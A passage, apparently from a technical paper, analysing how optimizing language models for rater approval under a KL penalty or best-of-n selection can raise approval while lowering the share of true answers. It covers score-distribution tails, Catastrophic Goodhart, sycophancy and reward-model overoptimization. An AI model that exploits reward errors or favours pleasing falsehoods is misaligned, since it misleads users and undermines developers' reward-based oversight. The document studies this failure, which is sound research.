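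The direction is then certain, but the gain can be small. As β grows, the ratio M_T/M_F rises toward q_T/q_F and never exceeds it. If 60% of true answers and 50% of false answers score 1, the odds of a true answer can grow by a factor of at most 1.2. From equal base shares, no tilt raises the true share above about 54.5%. Once nearly all the policy's answers score 1, the score can't separate the true ones from the false ones any further.

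If a checker gives 1 to true answers and 0 to all others, tilting multiplies the odds of a true answer by exp(β), which grows without bound as β increases. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1, where each round's optimal policy depends on the reward, the reference policy and the previous policy's success statistics. He shows that under a KL penalty the probability of success converges to a value above that of the reference policy. Success here means receiving a reward of 1, so a wrong program can succeed by passing an incomplete set of tests.

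The exception, in which means decide the ranking, requires each answer to have a fixed score of 0 or 1. Thumbs-up votes are binary, but they often fail this condition because raters disagree about the same answer. An optimizer that maximizes expected votes responds to the probability that an answer receives a thumbs-up, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores 0.60, 0.45 and 0.95 in the two-point example could be such probabilities, and the reversal would still occur.

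### Why prompts need separate comparisons

Tilting shifts probability only among answers to the same prompt, and each prompt has its own Z. Comparing true and false answers pooled across many prompts can therefore give the opposite result from comparing them within each prompt.

Suppose the base policy answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard prompt correctly 10% of the time. True answers score 2 on the easy prompt and 0 on the hard one, and false answers score half a point more than true ones on each prompt. In a pool with equally many answers from each prompt, true answers average 1.8 and false ones 0.7, because most true answers come from the easy prompt, where scores are higher. Yet at β = 1 the share of true answers falls from 90% to 85% on the easy prompt and from 10% to 6% on the hard one, and it keeps falling on both as β increases.

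The two-point offset, like any constant added to all of a prompt's scores, does not change the optimized policy. Shapira and colleagues remove such offsets in their experiments by centering scores within each prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of selection across prompts, tested the effect of subtracting one offset per prompt on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset. None of the 18 adjustments for each scorer changed the order of answers within a prompt. Such offsets can still determine the result of a comparison that pools answers across prompts.

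Centering the scores removes one source of error, but pooling prompts can still give the wrong true share. Suppose ten prompts each have equal base shares of one true and one false answer. The true answer scores one point higher than the false one on nine prompts and six points lower on the tenth. At β = 1, the true share rises to 73% on each of the nine and falls to 0.2% on the tenth, for an average of 66%. If we instead center the scores and compute one M_T and one M_F from all ten prompts, the tenth prompt's false answer makes up most of M_F, and the formula gives a true share of 37%. That would be correct only if the policy could give the tenth prompt's false answer in reply to the other nine prompts. *Whether or Where?* describes a similar problem in pooled score data, where a minority group with a bad upper tail can determine which answers occupy the top quantiles.

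The right procedure is to calculate the change for each prompt and then average the changes. Shapira and colleagues do this for sycophancy in Corollary 1, dividing each prompt's covariance by that prompt's own Z before averaging. In its experiments, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise tilts each prompt's own pool of 8,192 sampled answers and calculates the reward and KL divergence within that pool before averaging over prompts.

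Even for small β, a plain average of the prompts' edges can have the wrong sign. The share of true answers on a prompt initially changes at a rate of p(1 − p)δ, so prompts on which the base policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong contribute little to the average change. Suppose one prompt has p = 0.5 and δ = −0.2, while another has p = 0.98 and δ = 1. The edges average +0.4, but the rates of change are −0.05 and about +0.02, so the average share of true answers initially falls.

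Pooling answers from different base policies creates a related problem, because M_T and M_F are averages under a single policy. In *Whether or Where?*, one reward model, Eurus, scored different models' solutions to the same programming problems. The paper's measure of the upper tail, on which a negative value indicates a bad tail, was +0.130 for Llama 3 8B's solutions and −0.127 for Claude 3 Haiku's.

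## How the spread and tails of approval set the point of reversal

For some common shapes of score distribution, a few numbers determine the log-odds shift L(β), as well as the tilt strength at which true answers stop gaining share and the tilt strength at which they fall below their base share.

### Gaussian scores

Suppose the scores within each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying its density by exp(βr) and completing the square in the exponent produces a constant times another Gaussian, which has the same variance and a mean of μ + βσ². The constant is the moment generating function:

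M(β) = exp(βμ + β²σ²/2).

Let v be the false answers' variance minus the true answers' variance. Taking the logarithm of M for each class and subtracting gives

L(β) = βδ − β²v/2.

The effect of the average edge δ is proportional to β, and the effect of the difference in spread is proportional to β². As β grows, a more varied class therefore eventually overtakes a less varied one, however far behind it starts.

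In the main example, half of the base policy's answers are true. True scores follow N(0.5, 1) and false scores follow N(0, 1.5), where the second number is the variance, so δ and v are both 0.5. A random true answer outscores a random false one about 62% of the time. The table gives the share of true answers for this case and two others with the same δ. In one, both classes have a score variance of 1, and in the other, true scores have variance 1.5 and false scores have variance 1.

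| β | True share, false answers more varied (v = 0.5) | KL in that case (nats) | True share, equal variances (v = 0) | True share, true answers more varied (v = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.16 | 56.2% | 57.7% |
| 1 | 56.2% | 0.62 | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| 1.5 | 54.7% | 1.38 | 67.9% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 32% | 6.1 | 81.8% | 97.7% |

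In the first case, the slope of L is δ − βv, so the share of true answers peaks at β = δ/v = 1. It returns to its base value at β = 2δ/v = 2 and keeps falling. The reversal comes from a small part of the base policy. An answer is more likely to be true than false if it scores between about −0.15 and 3.15. Fewer than one in 200 base answers score above that range, but at β = 3 most of the optimized policy's answers do.

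The log-odds gain at the peak is δ²/(2v). Halving the edge to 0.25 therefore halves the reversal point, from β = 2 to β = 1, but quarters the peak gain, from 0.25 to 0.0625. The best achievable true share drops from 56.2% to 51.6%. The KL divergence at the reversal point also falls by a factor of four, from 2.5 to 0.625 nats, because it equals

2δ²[σ_T²/v² + (1 − p)/v],

where σ_T² is the true answers' variance. A slightly smaller edge can thus use up much of a KL budget's safety margin. Rescaling all the scores changes the β at which reversal happens, but neither the peak gain nor the divergence at reversal.

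### When the spread favors true answers

If v is zero, L(β) is βδ, so any positive edge, however small, drives the true share toward 100% as β grows. An edge of 0.05 needs ten times the tilt strength that an edge of 0.5 needs to reach the same share. The variances are equal when, for example, true answers get a fixed bonus on a score whose distribution is otherwise the same in both classes.

If v is negative, the gain accelerates with β, and true answers can take the larger share even when their mean score is lower. Suppose true scores follow N(0, 1.5) and false scores follow N(0.5, 1), the reverse of the main example. The true share falls to 43.8% at β = 1, recovers to 50% at β = 2 and reaches 68% at β = 3. A developer who stopped at β = 1 would conclude that optimizing for approval reduces the share of true answers on this prompt, although a tilt above β = 2 would have increased it.

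The formula treats the two classes symmetrically, so a developer has to learn the sign of v from the scores. Gui and colleagues prove a related result, which they call "scale beats shift", for Gaussian errors whose variance depends on an answer's true quality. As a score becomes more extreme, the expected quality of the answers that receive it approaches the quality level with the noisiest scores. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, the answers with the highest scores tend to be the worst. The conditions for a reversal here, a positive δ and a positive v, are the same as in the best-of-n model by Yano and colleagues.

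The Gaussian formula is only as accurate as the Gaussian fit in the part of the tail that the tilt reaches. At β = 3, the false answers in the main example have a tilted mean score of 4.5, which about one false answer in 8,000 exceeds before tilting. At β = 10, their tilted mean would be 15, which only about one in 10³⁴ exceeds before tilting, so no one could collect enough answers to check the fit there.

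### Skewness

Two classes can have the same mean and variance and still respond differently to a tilt. The logarithm of M has the expansion

log M(β) = βκ₁ + β²κ₂/2 + β³κ₃/6 + …,

where κ₁ is the mean, κ₂ the variance and κ₃ the *third cumulant*, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is positive when the longer tail lies above the mean and negative when it lies below. If the means and variances match, then for small β

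L(β) ≈ β³(κ₃ of true answers − κ₃ of false answers)/6.

Suppose 90% of true answers score 1/3 and the other 10% score −3, perhaps because raters dislike a few truths intensely. Suppose also that 90% of false answers score −1/3 and the other 10% score 3. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but the third cumulant is about −2.67 for true answers and +2.67 for false ones. If the two classes have equal shares under the base policy, the true share falls to 47% at β = 0.5, 32% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 2. The cubic approximation gives L = −0.111 at β = 0.5, close to the exact −0.109, but at β = 1 it gives −0.89, while the exact value is −0.74.

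Given such a difference, a small advantage δ in the true answers' average score delays the reversal only slightly. If the variances are equal and k is the false answers' third cumulant minus the true answers', the approximation gives a reversal at β = √(6δ/k). In the example, adding 0.1 to every true answer's score would delay the reversal only to about β = 0.34.

### Bounded scores

When scores have a maximum, a large β favors the class with the higher maximum. Suppose a fraction q of false answers achieve the top score, which exceeds the best true answer's score by g. Then M_F is at least q · exp(β · top score), while M_T is at most exp(β · (top score − g)). False answers must therefore have gained probability relative to true ones by the time β reaches log(1/q)/g.

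The bound rises slowly as high-scoring false answers become rarer, because it depends only on the logarithm of their share q. If 1% of false answers score 2 points above every true answer, a tilt strength of β = 2.3 guarantees that false answers as a class gain probability. If the share is 100 times smaller, at one in 10,000, the bound only doubles to 4.6.

If both classes can reach the same maximum score, the true share approaches the fraction of maximum-scoring base answers that are true. This happens when a developer clips scores at a ceiling. In the main Gaussian example, the true share approaches zero at large β without clipping, 57% with all scores clipped at 2, and 39% with them clipped at 3.5. The limit is higher than the base share of true answers only if the ceiling is below about 2.7, the score that the same fraction of each class exceeds.

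### Exponential and heavy tails

Some distributions produce extreme scores much more often than a Gaussian with the same variance. The Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, has

M(β) = exp(βμ)/(1 − β²σ²/2)

as long as β is below √2/σ, and an infinite M from there on. If we keep the means and variances of the main example but make both classes Laplace, the reversal comes at about β = 0.92 instead of 2. The true share is 45% at β = 1 and approaches zero as β nears 1.15, where M_F becomes infinite. Matching the mean and variance of the scores is therefore not enough to locate the reversal.

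A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(ax) · P(r > x) grows without limit for every positive a. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are examples. For any score x, M(β) is at least exp(βx) · P(r > x), so M(β) is infinite at every positive β. The normalizer Z is therefore infinite, and the tilted policy does not exist. The training objective has no maximum, because for every policy, another has a higher score net of the penalty. If both classes are heavy-tailed, L(β) is the difference of two infinities, so it is undefined and cannot be used for prediction.

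### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as the sum of an answer's utility, meaning its true value, and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper shows that if the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, so a KL penalty fails to prevent them.

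The proof constructs such a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Relative probabilities within each side of the threshold stay the same. The average score rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t)/P(r > t)), where P is the base probability. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

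For example, suppose the base probability of scoring above t is t⁻³, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, and its average score rises by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a base probability of exp(−t), the construction would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

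Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small, so if utility is light-tailed, its average stays close to the base value even as the average proxy reward becomes very large. Truth is light-tailed because it is either 0 or 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of true answers can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 1.2 percentage points at 0.0003 nats. Under the theorem, approval can therefore rise enormously with almost no gain in truth, but a large loss of truth would require a larger KL divergence.

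The result allows error and utility to be dependent, but it assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, as it usually does in RLHF. It shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training could instead take a path where reward and KL divergence both grow and utility may grow too. They still think a bad outcome is likely under a fixed KL cap. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, the frequency of answers that exploit the error, and the severity of those exploits. Once severe exploits provide most of the reward, reducing their frequency loses more reward than reducing ordinary quality, so the policy lowers quality to stay within the cap.

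Any real model has a maximum answer length, which keeps Z finite but also means the heavy-tail condition is never literally met. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. An optimum then exists, but it can be just as extreme as with a true heavy tail. If one answer in a billion scores 1,000 and the rest score close to zero, that answer outweighs all the others combined once β exceeds about 0.02. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the theorem describes a possible failure and does not by itself explain the failures of existing reward models.

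### What changes when error depends on truth

The paper also proves that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The corresponding case for truth is the fixed bonus, under which tilting drives the share of true answers toward 100%.

When errors are heavy-tailed but independent of truth, strong selection for high scores barely favors true answers, though it doesn't favor false ones. Kwa and colleagues study this case with a different model of optimization, which keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average utility returns to its base value, because extreme scores come mostly from extreme errors and carry almost no information about truth. Suppose truth adds one point to an error that exceeds x with probability x⁻³. Keeping only scores above 10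 multiplies the odds of a true answer by 1.37, but raising the threshold to 100 reduces that factor to 1.03.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outcomes. With Gaussian errors, it finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

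Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They also model optimization as keeping only scores above a threshold. When goal and error are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance, the goal still grows without limit as the threshold rises, whatever the correlation between the two. Exponential tilting gives the same result, since it raises the mean goal by β times the goal's covariance with the score, which is positive under their assumption. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors are tied to low values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as the threshold rises.

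These results are compatible because the error can depend on the goal in different ways. In a joint Gaussian, the average error can shift with the goal, but its spread is the same at every level. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only the spread changes. Utility, which is the goal here, follows a standard Gaussian. The error has mean zero at every level of utility, but its variance is 4 for utilities between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. The highest scores then come from mediocre answers with large errors. Average utility among those answers tends to zero, and a positive v has the same effect on truth.

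A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the paper, concluded that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence". That is too strong when scores are light-tailed and answers can be sampled and labeled as true or false, because L(β) requires only the score distributions of true and false answers, however truth and error are related. The claim is more reasonable for tails too rare to sample.

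A different penalty can prevent the runaway reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_y π(y) (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1),

which charges more for large increases in an answer's probability and approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2, the construction with the t⁻³ tail costs about 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so moving the threshold outward no longer makes it cheaper. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget allows only a finite gain in reward for tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. This includes many heavy tails but not power laws, although at order 2 a finite variance is enough to bound the gain.

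Zhang and colleagues show that, under a Rényi penalty of order 2, the optimal policy drops every answer that scores below a threshold and multiplies the base probability of each remaining answer by the amount its score exceeds that threshold. The threshold rises with the budget. In the main Gaussian example, false answers gain on true ones once the threshold passes about 2.3. The penalty limits how much approval the policy can get from extreme answers, but it doesn't prevent this reversal.

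### Why false answers might have wider or narrower approval

Approval may vary more among false answers than among true ones because false answers don't have to fit the facts and can include whatever a rater would most like to hear. The astronaut's testimony about the Great Wall, for example, is vivid because someone invented it. Since there are more false claims to choose from, the best-liked false answer may well get more approval than the best-liked true one, even if most false answers are dull.

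Freedom also produces absurd answers that raters reject. These widen the distribution of false answers' scores at the low end, which does not help false answers overtake true ones. Suppose every true answer scores 1, while 90% of false answers score 0.5 and 10% score −5. The variance is 2.7 higher for false answers, so the Gaussian formula predicts a reversal at about β = 0.77. No reversal ever occurs, because every false answer scores below every true one. The argument from freedom requires false answers to have a longer upper tail, which a larger variance alone does not establish.

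The rule for classifying answers could create such a tail. If a single wrong statement makes a whole answer false, long and detailed answers are more likely to count as false because they contain more statements. If raters also reward detail, the false class will include many of the highest-scoring answers. A more lenient rule would move some of them into the true class without changing any scores.

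Detection has the opposite effect, because a rater who notices a falsehood can mark the answer down however well it reads. This limits how high false answers can score, a limit true answers do not face. Shapira and colleagues argue similarly about sycophancy that if preferences reliably reward accuracy, corrections should score higher in the upper tail as well as on average. This depends on raters catching the most persuasive falsehoods, which may be the hardest to catch.

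False answers may also be more alike than true ones. If a model's errors on a prompt mostly repeat one popular misconception in similar words, their scores will cluster, while the scores of true answers will spread out, because those answers range from a bare "no" to a full explanation that raters admire. This would make v negative and lengthen the upper tail of the true answers' scores. Raters' dislike of unwelcome truths would also make v negative, but it would do so by adding low scores to the true class, which doesn't help true answers under a strong tilt.

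Earlier experiments had found that utility falls under heavy optimization, which the theorem of Kwa and colleagues rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. They conjecture that error and utility are dependent, because answers with very high errors may activate features in the reward model that are undesirable in terms of true utility. They do not explain why such answers have low utility, but they raise the possibility of building reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value.

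## Converting between best-of-n and a KL budget

The reversal points so far are stated in terms of the tilt strength β or the KL divergence, but a developer who uses best-of-n chooses a number of samples, n. Converting n to a KL divergence in nats requires almost no information about the scores, while converting it to β requires knowing how they are distributed.

### The best-of-n distribution

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that no two sampled answers ever tie. For an answer drawn from the base policy, the base quantile U, the fraction of base-policy answers that score no higher, is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n returns answer y with probability

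π_n(y) = π₀(y) · n · U(y)^(n−1).

An answer gains probability when n·U^(n−1) is greater than 1, where U is the answer's quantile among the base scores. The cutoff is the median at n = 2, the 83rd percentile at n = 16 and about the 99.3rd at n = 1,024. Like the break-even score under tilting, the cutoff rises as optimization gets stronger.

The factor n·U^(n−1) is at most n, so best-of-16 makes an answer at most 16 times as common as it was in the base policy, however high its score. Under tilting, the factor is exp(βr)/Z, which keeps growing with the score. Because the best-of-n factor is bounded, best-of-n is well defined even when scores are so heavy-tailed that the tilted policy does not exist.

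The average of U under best-of-n is n/(n + 1). This is the *win rate*, the probability that the returned answer outscores a fresh answer from the base policy. It is 67% at n = 2 and 94% at n = 16.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The KL divergence is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of n·U^(n−1), which is log n + (n − 1) log U. Under the density n·u^(n−1), log U averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

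KL(π_n‖π₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n, the best-of-n KL formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is close to log n − 1, so a KL budget of K nats corresponds to about exp(K + 1) samples. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to about 60,000 samples, far more than anyone would draw for an ordinary query.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. This is because a language model has a discrete set of answers and can produce the same one twice, and a repeated answer adds nothing to choose from.

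Ties can only lower the divergence. If each draw comes with a random number that is used to break ties, no two pairs of answer and random number are equal, so the formula is exact for the distribution over pairs. Discarding the random numbers leaves the distribution over answers, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence. The argument covers both repeated answers and different answers with the same score.

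The formula can give a value far above the actual KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely answers, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse answer with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so its KL divergence from the base policy approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it. At n = 1,024, the formula gives 5.93 nats. On the Great Wall prompt, where each kind of answer has a single score, best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.17 nats and the formula gives 3.62.

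The formula is usually accurate for long answers, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a base probability above ε, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)ε. With n = 64 and ε at one in a million, the error is below 0.01 nats. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it was noticeably too high once n reached about 20.

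For such prompts, they propose an estimate based on the base probability ε of the answer that best-of-n returned. If q = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is the probability that n draws include that answer at least once, the estimate is

(1 − q)[log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + q log(q/ε).

When nε is very small, q is close to zero and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. When nε is large, q is close to 1 and the estimate is about log(1/ε), which does not depend on n. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials supported it.

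### Best-of-n as a tilt on log U

The best-of-n factor can be written as an exponential:

n · U^(n−1) = exp((n − 1) log U) / (1/n).

Best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy with log U as the score, n − 1 as the tilt strength and 1/n as the normalizer. The earlier formula for the KL divergence of a tilt, β times the tilted mean score minus log Z, gives the correct value, (n − 1)(−1/n) + log n. Every general result about exponential tilts, including the rule for the share of true answers, therefore applies to best-of-n with log U in place of r. No policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy has a higher average log U.

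Any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves U, and therefore best-of-n, unchanged. For example, if a developer replaces each Gaussian score r with exp(r), best-of-n returns the same answers. But the new scores are lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed, so in the idealized continuous case the tilted policy no longer exists for any positive β.

Best-of-n and tilting coincide for only one shape of score distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, when there are no ties, best-of-n is a tilt on r exactly when r is a constant plus a positive multiple of log U. Such scores have a ceiling, and their distance below it follows an exponential distribution. If the average distance is s, tilting at β is the same as best-of-n with n − 1 = βs.

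When the set of answers is discrete, the two policies differ slightly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider d equally likely answers with scores of this form and find that, for n of at least 4, the KL divergence between the policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With ten answers and n = 10, that is about 0.0016 nats.

### A conversion table for Gaussian scores

When scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, tilting raises their mean by βσ² and has a KL divergence of β²σ²/2. Setting this equal to the divergence of best-of-n gives

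βσ = √(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)).

The increase in mean score, measured in standard deviations, is also βσ under the matching tilt. Under best-of-n, it is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws.

| n | KL (nats) | Matching βσ, also the tilt's gain in mean score (standard deviations) | Gain in mean score, best-of-n (standard deviations) | KL of best-of-n from the matching tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
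| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 3.02 | 2.83 | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.44 | 3.25 | 0.68 |

To use the table, a developer has to measure σ from the scores of many base-policy answers to the same prompt. If σ is 1.5, best-of-16 matches a tilt strength of 1.92/1.5, or 1.28, which corresponds to a KL penalty coefficient of 0.78. If σ is 0.5, best-of-16 matches a tilt strength of 3.83. Unlike a fixed β, a fixed n gives nearly the same KL divergence on every prompt, as long as answers rarely repeat.

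### How close the two methods are

In the Gaussian case, best-of-n achieves 91% of the tilt's gain at n = 2 and 94% at n = 1,024. Its win rate is even closer to the optimum. The policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is a tilt on U itself. At the divergence of best-of-2, that policy wins 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the divergence of best-of-16, the two win rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

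Policies with similar win rates and KL divergences can still return quite different answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with three possible answers, whose base probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 changes these to about 0.01, 0.65 and 0.34, while the win-rate-optimal policy with the same divergence changes them to about 0.04, 0.55 and 0.41. The two policies' win rates are 71.7% and 72.4%, but the optimal policy returns the top answer more often, which matters if that answer is false.

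The same difference appears with Gaussian scores. Tilting leaves their standard deviation at σ, but best-of-16 reduces it to about 0.54σ. The tilt with the same KL divergence returns an answer below the base mean 2.8% of the time, while best-of-16 does so about once in 65,000 queries. The tilt also makes an answer four standard deviations above the base mean about 340 times as common as under the base policy, while best-of-16 makes it just under 16 times as common. Answers at least that good make up 1.9% of the tilted policy's output and 0.05% of best-of-16's.

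Kwa and colleagues, as well as Majka and El-Mhamdi, model optimization as keeping every answer that scores above a threshold and discarding the rest. If a fraction w of base answers pass the threshold, the KL divergence is log(1/w). A developer can implement this by sampling until an answer passes, which takes 1/w draws on average. At the divergence of best-of-16, w is about 16%, so an answer passes after about six draws on average. But for Gaussian scores at that divergence, the threshold raises the mean by 1.52 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16 and 1.92 for tilting.

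Much of the literature cites a stronger result, that best-of-n and tilting become equivalent. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved a version of it for very long answers, under the simplifying assumptions that each token is drawn independently from the same distribution and that the score is a sum of per-token scores. The number of samples also has to grow exponentially with the length of the answer, so that the KL budget per token stays fixed.

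Part of their argument follows from the earlier result that any policy π falls short of the highest possible J by (1/β) KL(π‖π_β). If a policy has the same KL divergence from the base policy as the tilted policy but a mean score lower by x, its divergence from the tilted policy is βx, which gives the last column of the table. A policy with almost the same mean score and KL budget as the tilted policy must therefore be similar to it, unless β is large. In a small example with three possible tokens, answers ten tokens long and n of about 3, Yang and colleagues found that the average token frequencies under best-of-n were already very close to those of the tilted policy.

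Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the score is a sum over adjacent contexts. They prove that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the length of the answer, goes to zero.

The total divergence can still grow. It rises from 0.04 to 0.68 nats in the table, and for Gaussian scores it grows without limit, roughly as ½ log log n. Two policies that are close per token may therefore return different kinds of complete answers.

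The assumptions also limit what the theorems imply for approval. A reward model usually scores a complete answer, and one false sentence can change how a rater judges the sentences around it, so the score is unlikely to be a sum of local parts. The required number of samples can also be enormous. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer would need exp(50) samples, or more than 10²¹.

### Sampling methods that come closer to the tilt

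*Soft best-of-n*, which Khalaf and colleagues study alongside ordinary best-of-n, draws n answers and returns answer i with probability proportional to exp(λr_i), where r_i is its score. When λ is zero, each of the n answers is equally likely to be returned, so the method matches the base policy. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the highest-scoring answer.

If λ stays fixed and n grows, soft best-of-n instead approaches the tilted policy with β = λ, because the average of exp(λr) over the n draws approaches the normalizer Z. For Gaussian scores, the variance of that average relative to Z² is (exp(λ²σ²) − 1)/n. Estimating Z to within about 10% therefore takes about 3,800 draws at λσ = 1.92, the tilt that matches best-of-16, and about 14 million at λσ = 3.44, which matches best-of-1,024. Most of these draws are needed to find the very rare answers that dominate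 a strong tilt.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which runs best-of-n with a random n. The method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one answer, and returns the best of that many samples. The probability that the returned answer has a quantile below u is u · exp(−μ(1 − u)), and differentiating gives the density

(1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

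The exponential part is a tilt on U with strength μ, and the factor 1 + μu changes the shape only slightly. When scores are uniformly distributed, Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the optimal tilt to reach the same mean score. Ordinary best-of-n needs about 0.02 nats more at n = 2, 3 or 4. Best-of-Poisson also has a continuous parameter, so a developer can match any KL budget instead of choosing among whole numbers of samples. (Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, for setting the parameters of all three methods.)

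They describe Best-of-Poisson as a training-free approximation to RLHF, and say that assuming uniform scores loses little generality because a developer can replace each score with its quantile. That is correct for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but for RLHF it changes the objective from maximizing the score r to maximizing its quantile U. Best-of-Poisson also uses only the order of the scores, and it never makes an answer more than μ + 1 times as common as under the reference policy. For Gaussian scores and large μ, it behaves almost like best-of-n with n near μ, so it is no better than best-of-n as a substitute for a tilt on r.

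### The square-root limit on score gains

However a developer optimizes, the KL budget limits how far the mean score can rise. Since J is at most (1/β) log Z, any policy with a KL divergence of K has a mean score of at most (K + log Z)/β. For Gaussian scores with mean μ₀, log Z is βμ₀ + β²σ²/2, so

gain in mean score ≤ K/β + βσ²/2.

This holds for every positive β. The right side is smallest at β = √(2K)/σ, which gives

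gain in mean score ≤ σ√(2K).

For Gaussian scores, the tilted policy attains this limit exactly. Doubling the gain requires four times the KL budget. For best-of-n, quadrupling the budget from 1.84 to 7.34 nats means increasing the number of samples from 16 to about 4,200.

The same limit applies to any score whose moment generating function is no larger than that of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the same mean. For any score between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 is large enough. If true answers score 1 and false answers score 0, the limit is √(K/2), the same bound that Pinsker's inequality gave for the change in the share of true answers.

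Scores with heavier tails can exceed the Gaussian limit. For a Laplace distribution with σ = 1, tilting at β = 1 raises the mean by 2 and has a KL divergence of 1.31 nats. A Gaussian score with the same standard deviation could gain at most 1.62 at that KL divergence. A measured gain above σ√(2K) is evidence that the score has a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian, if the estimates of σ and K are accurate.

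Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the square-root pattern well known with experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters, whose judgments are expensive, with a fixed "gold" reward model, then trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized against the proxies. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined as optimization continued.

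They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. This is consistent with the theory. The optimal KL-regularized policy has a mean proxy score at least as high as best-of-n at the same divergence, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning need not be that optimum. It can also drift from the base policy in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the score. Yang and colleagues likewise observe that best-of-n often does better in practice than more elaborate methods meant to reach the optimum.

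Converting a trained model's KL divergence into an equivalent n can therefore greatly overstate how strongly training selected for approval. Choosing the n that gives the same gain in mean score avoids this error. If training raised the mean score by 1.77 standard deviations, it raised the mean as much as best-of-16 would, even if the measured divergence is 10 nats.

### Best-of-n and tilting on the same answers

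*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the amount of preference data limits the gain. It models gold rewards as independent Gaussian draws and proves that a policy that learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons satisfies

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

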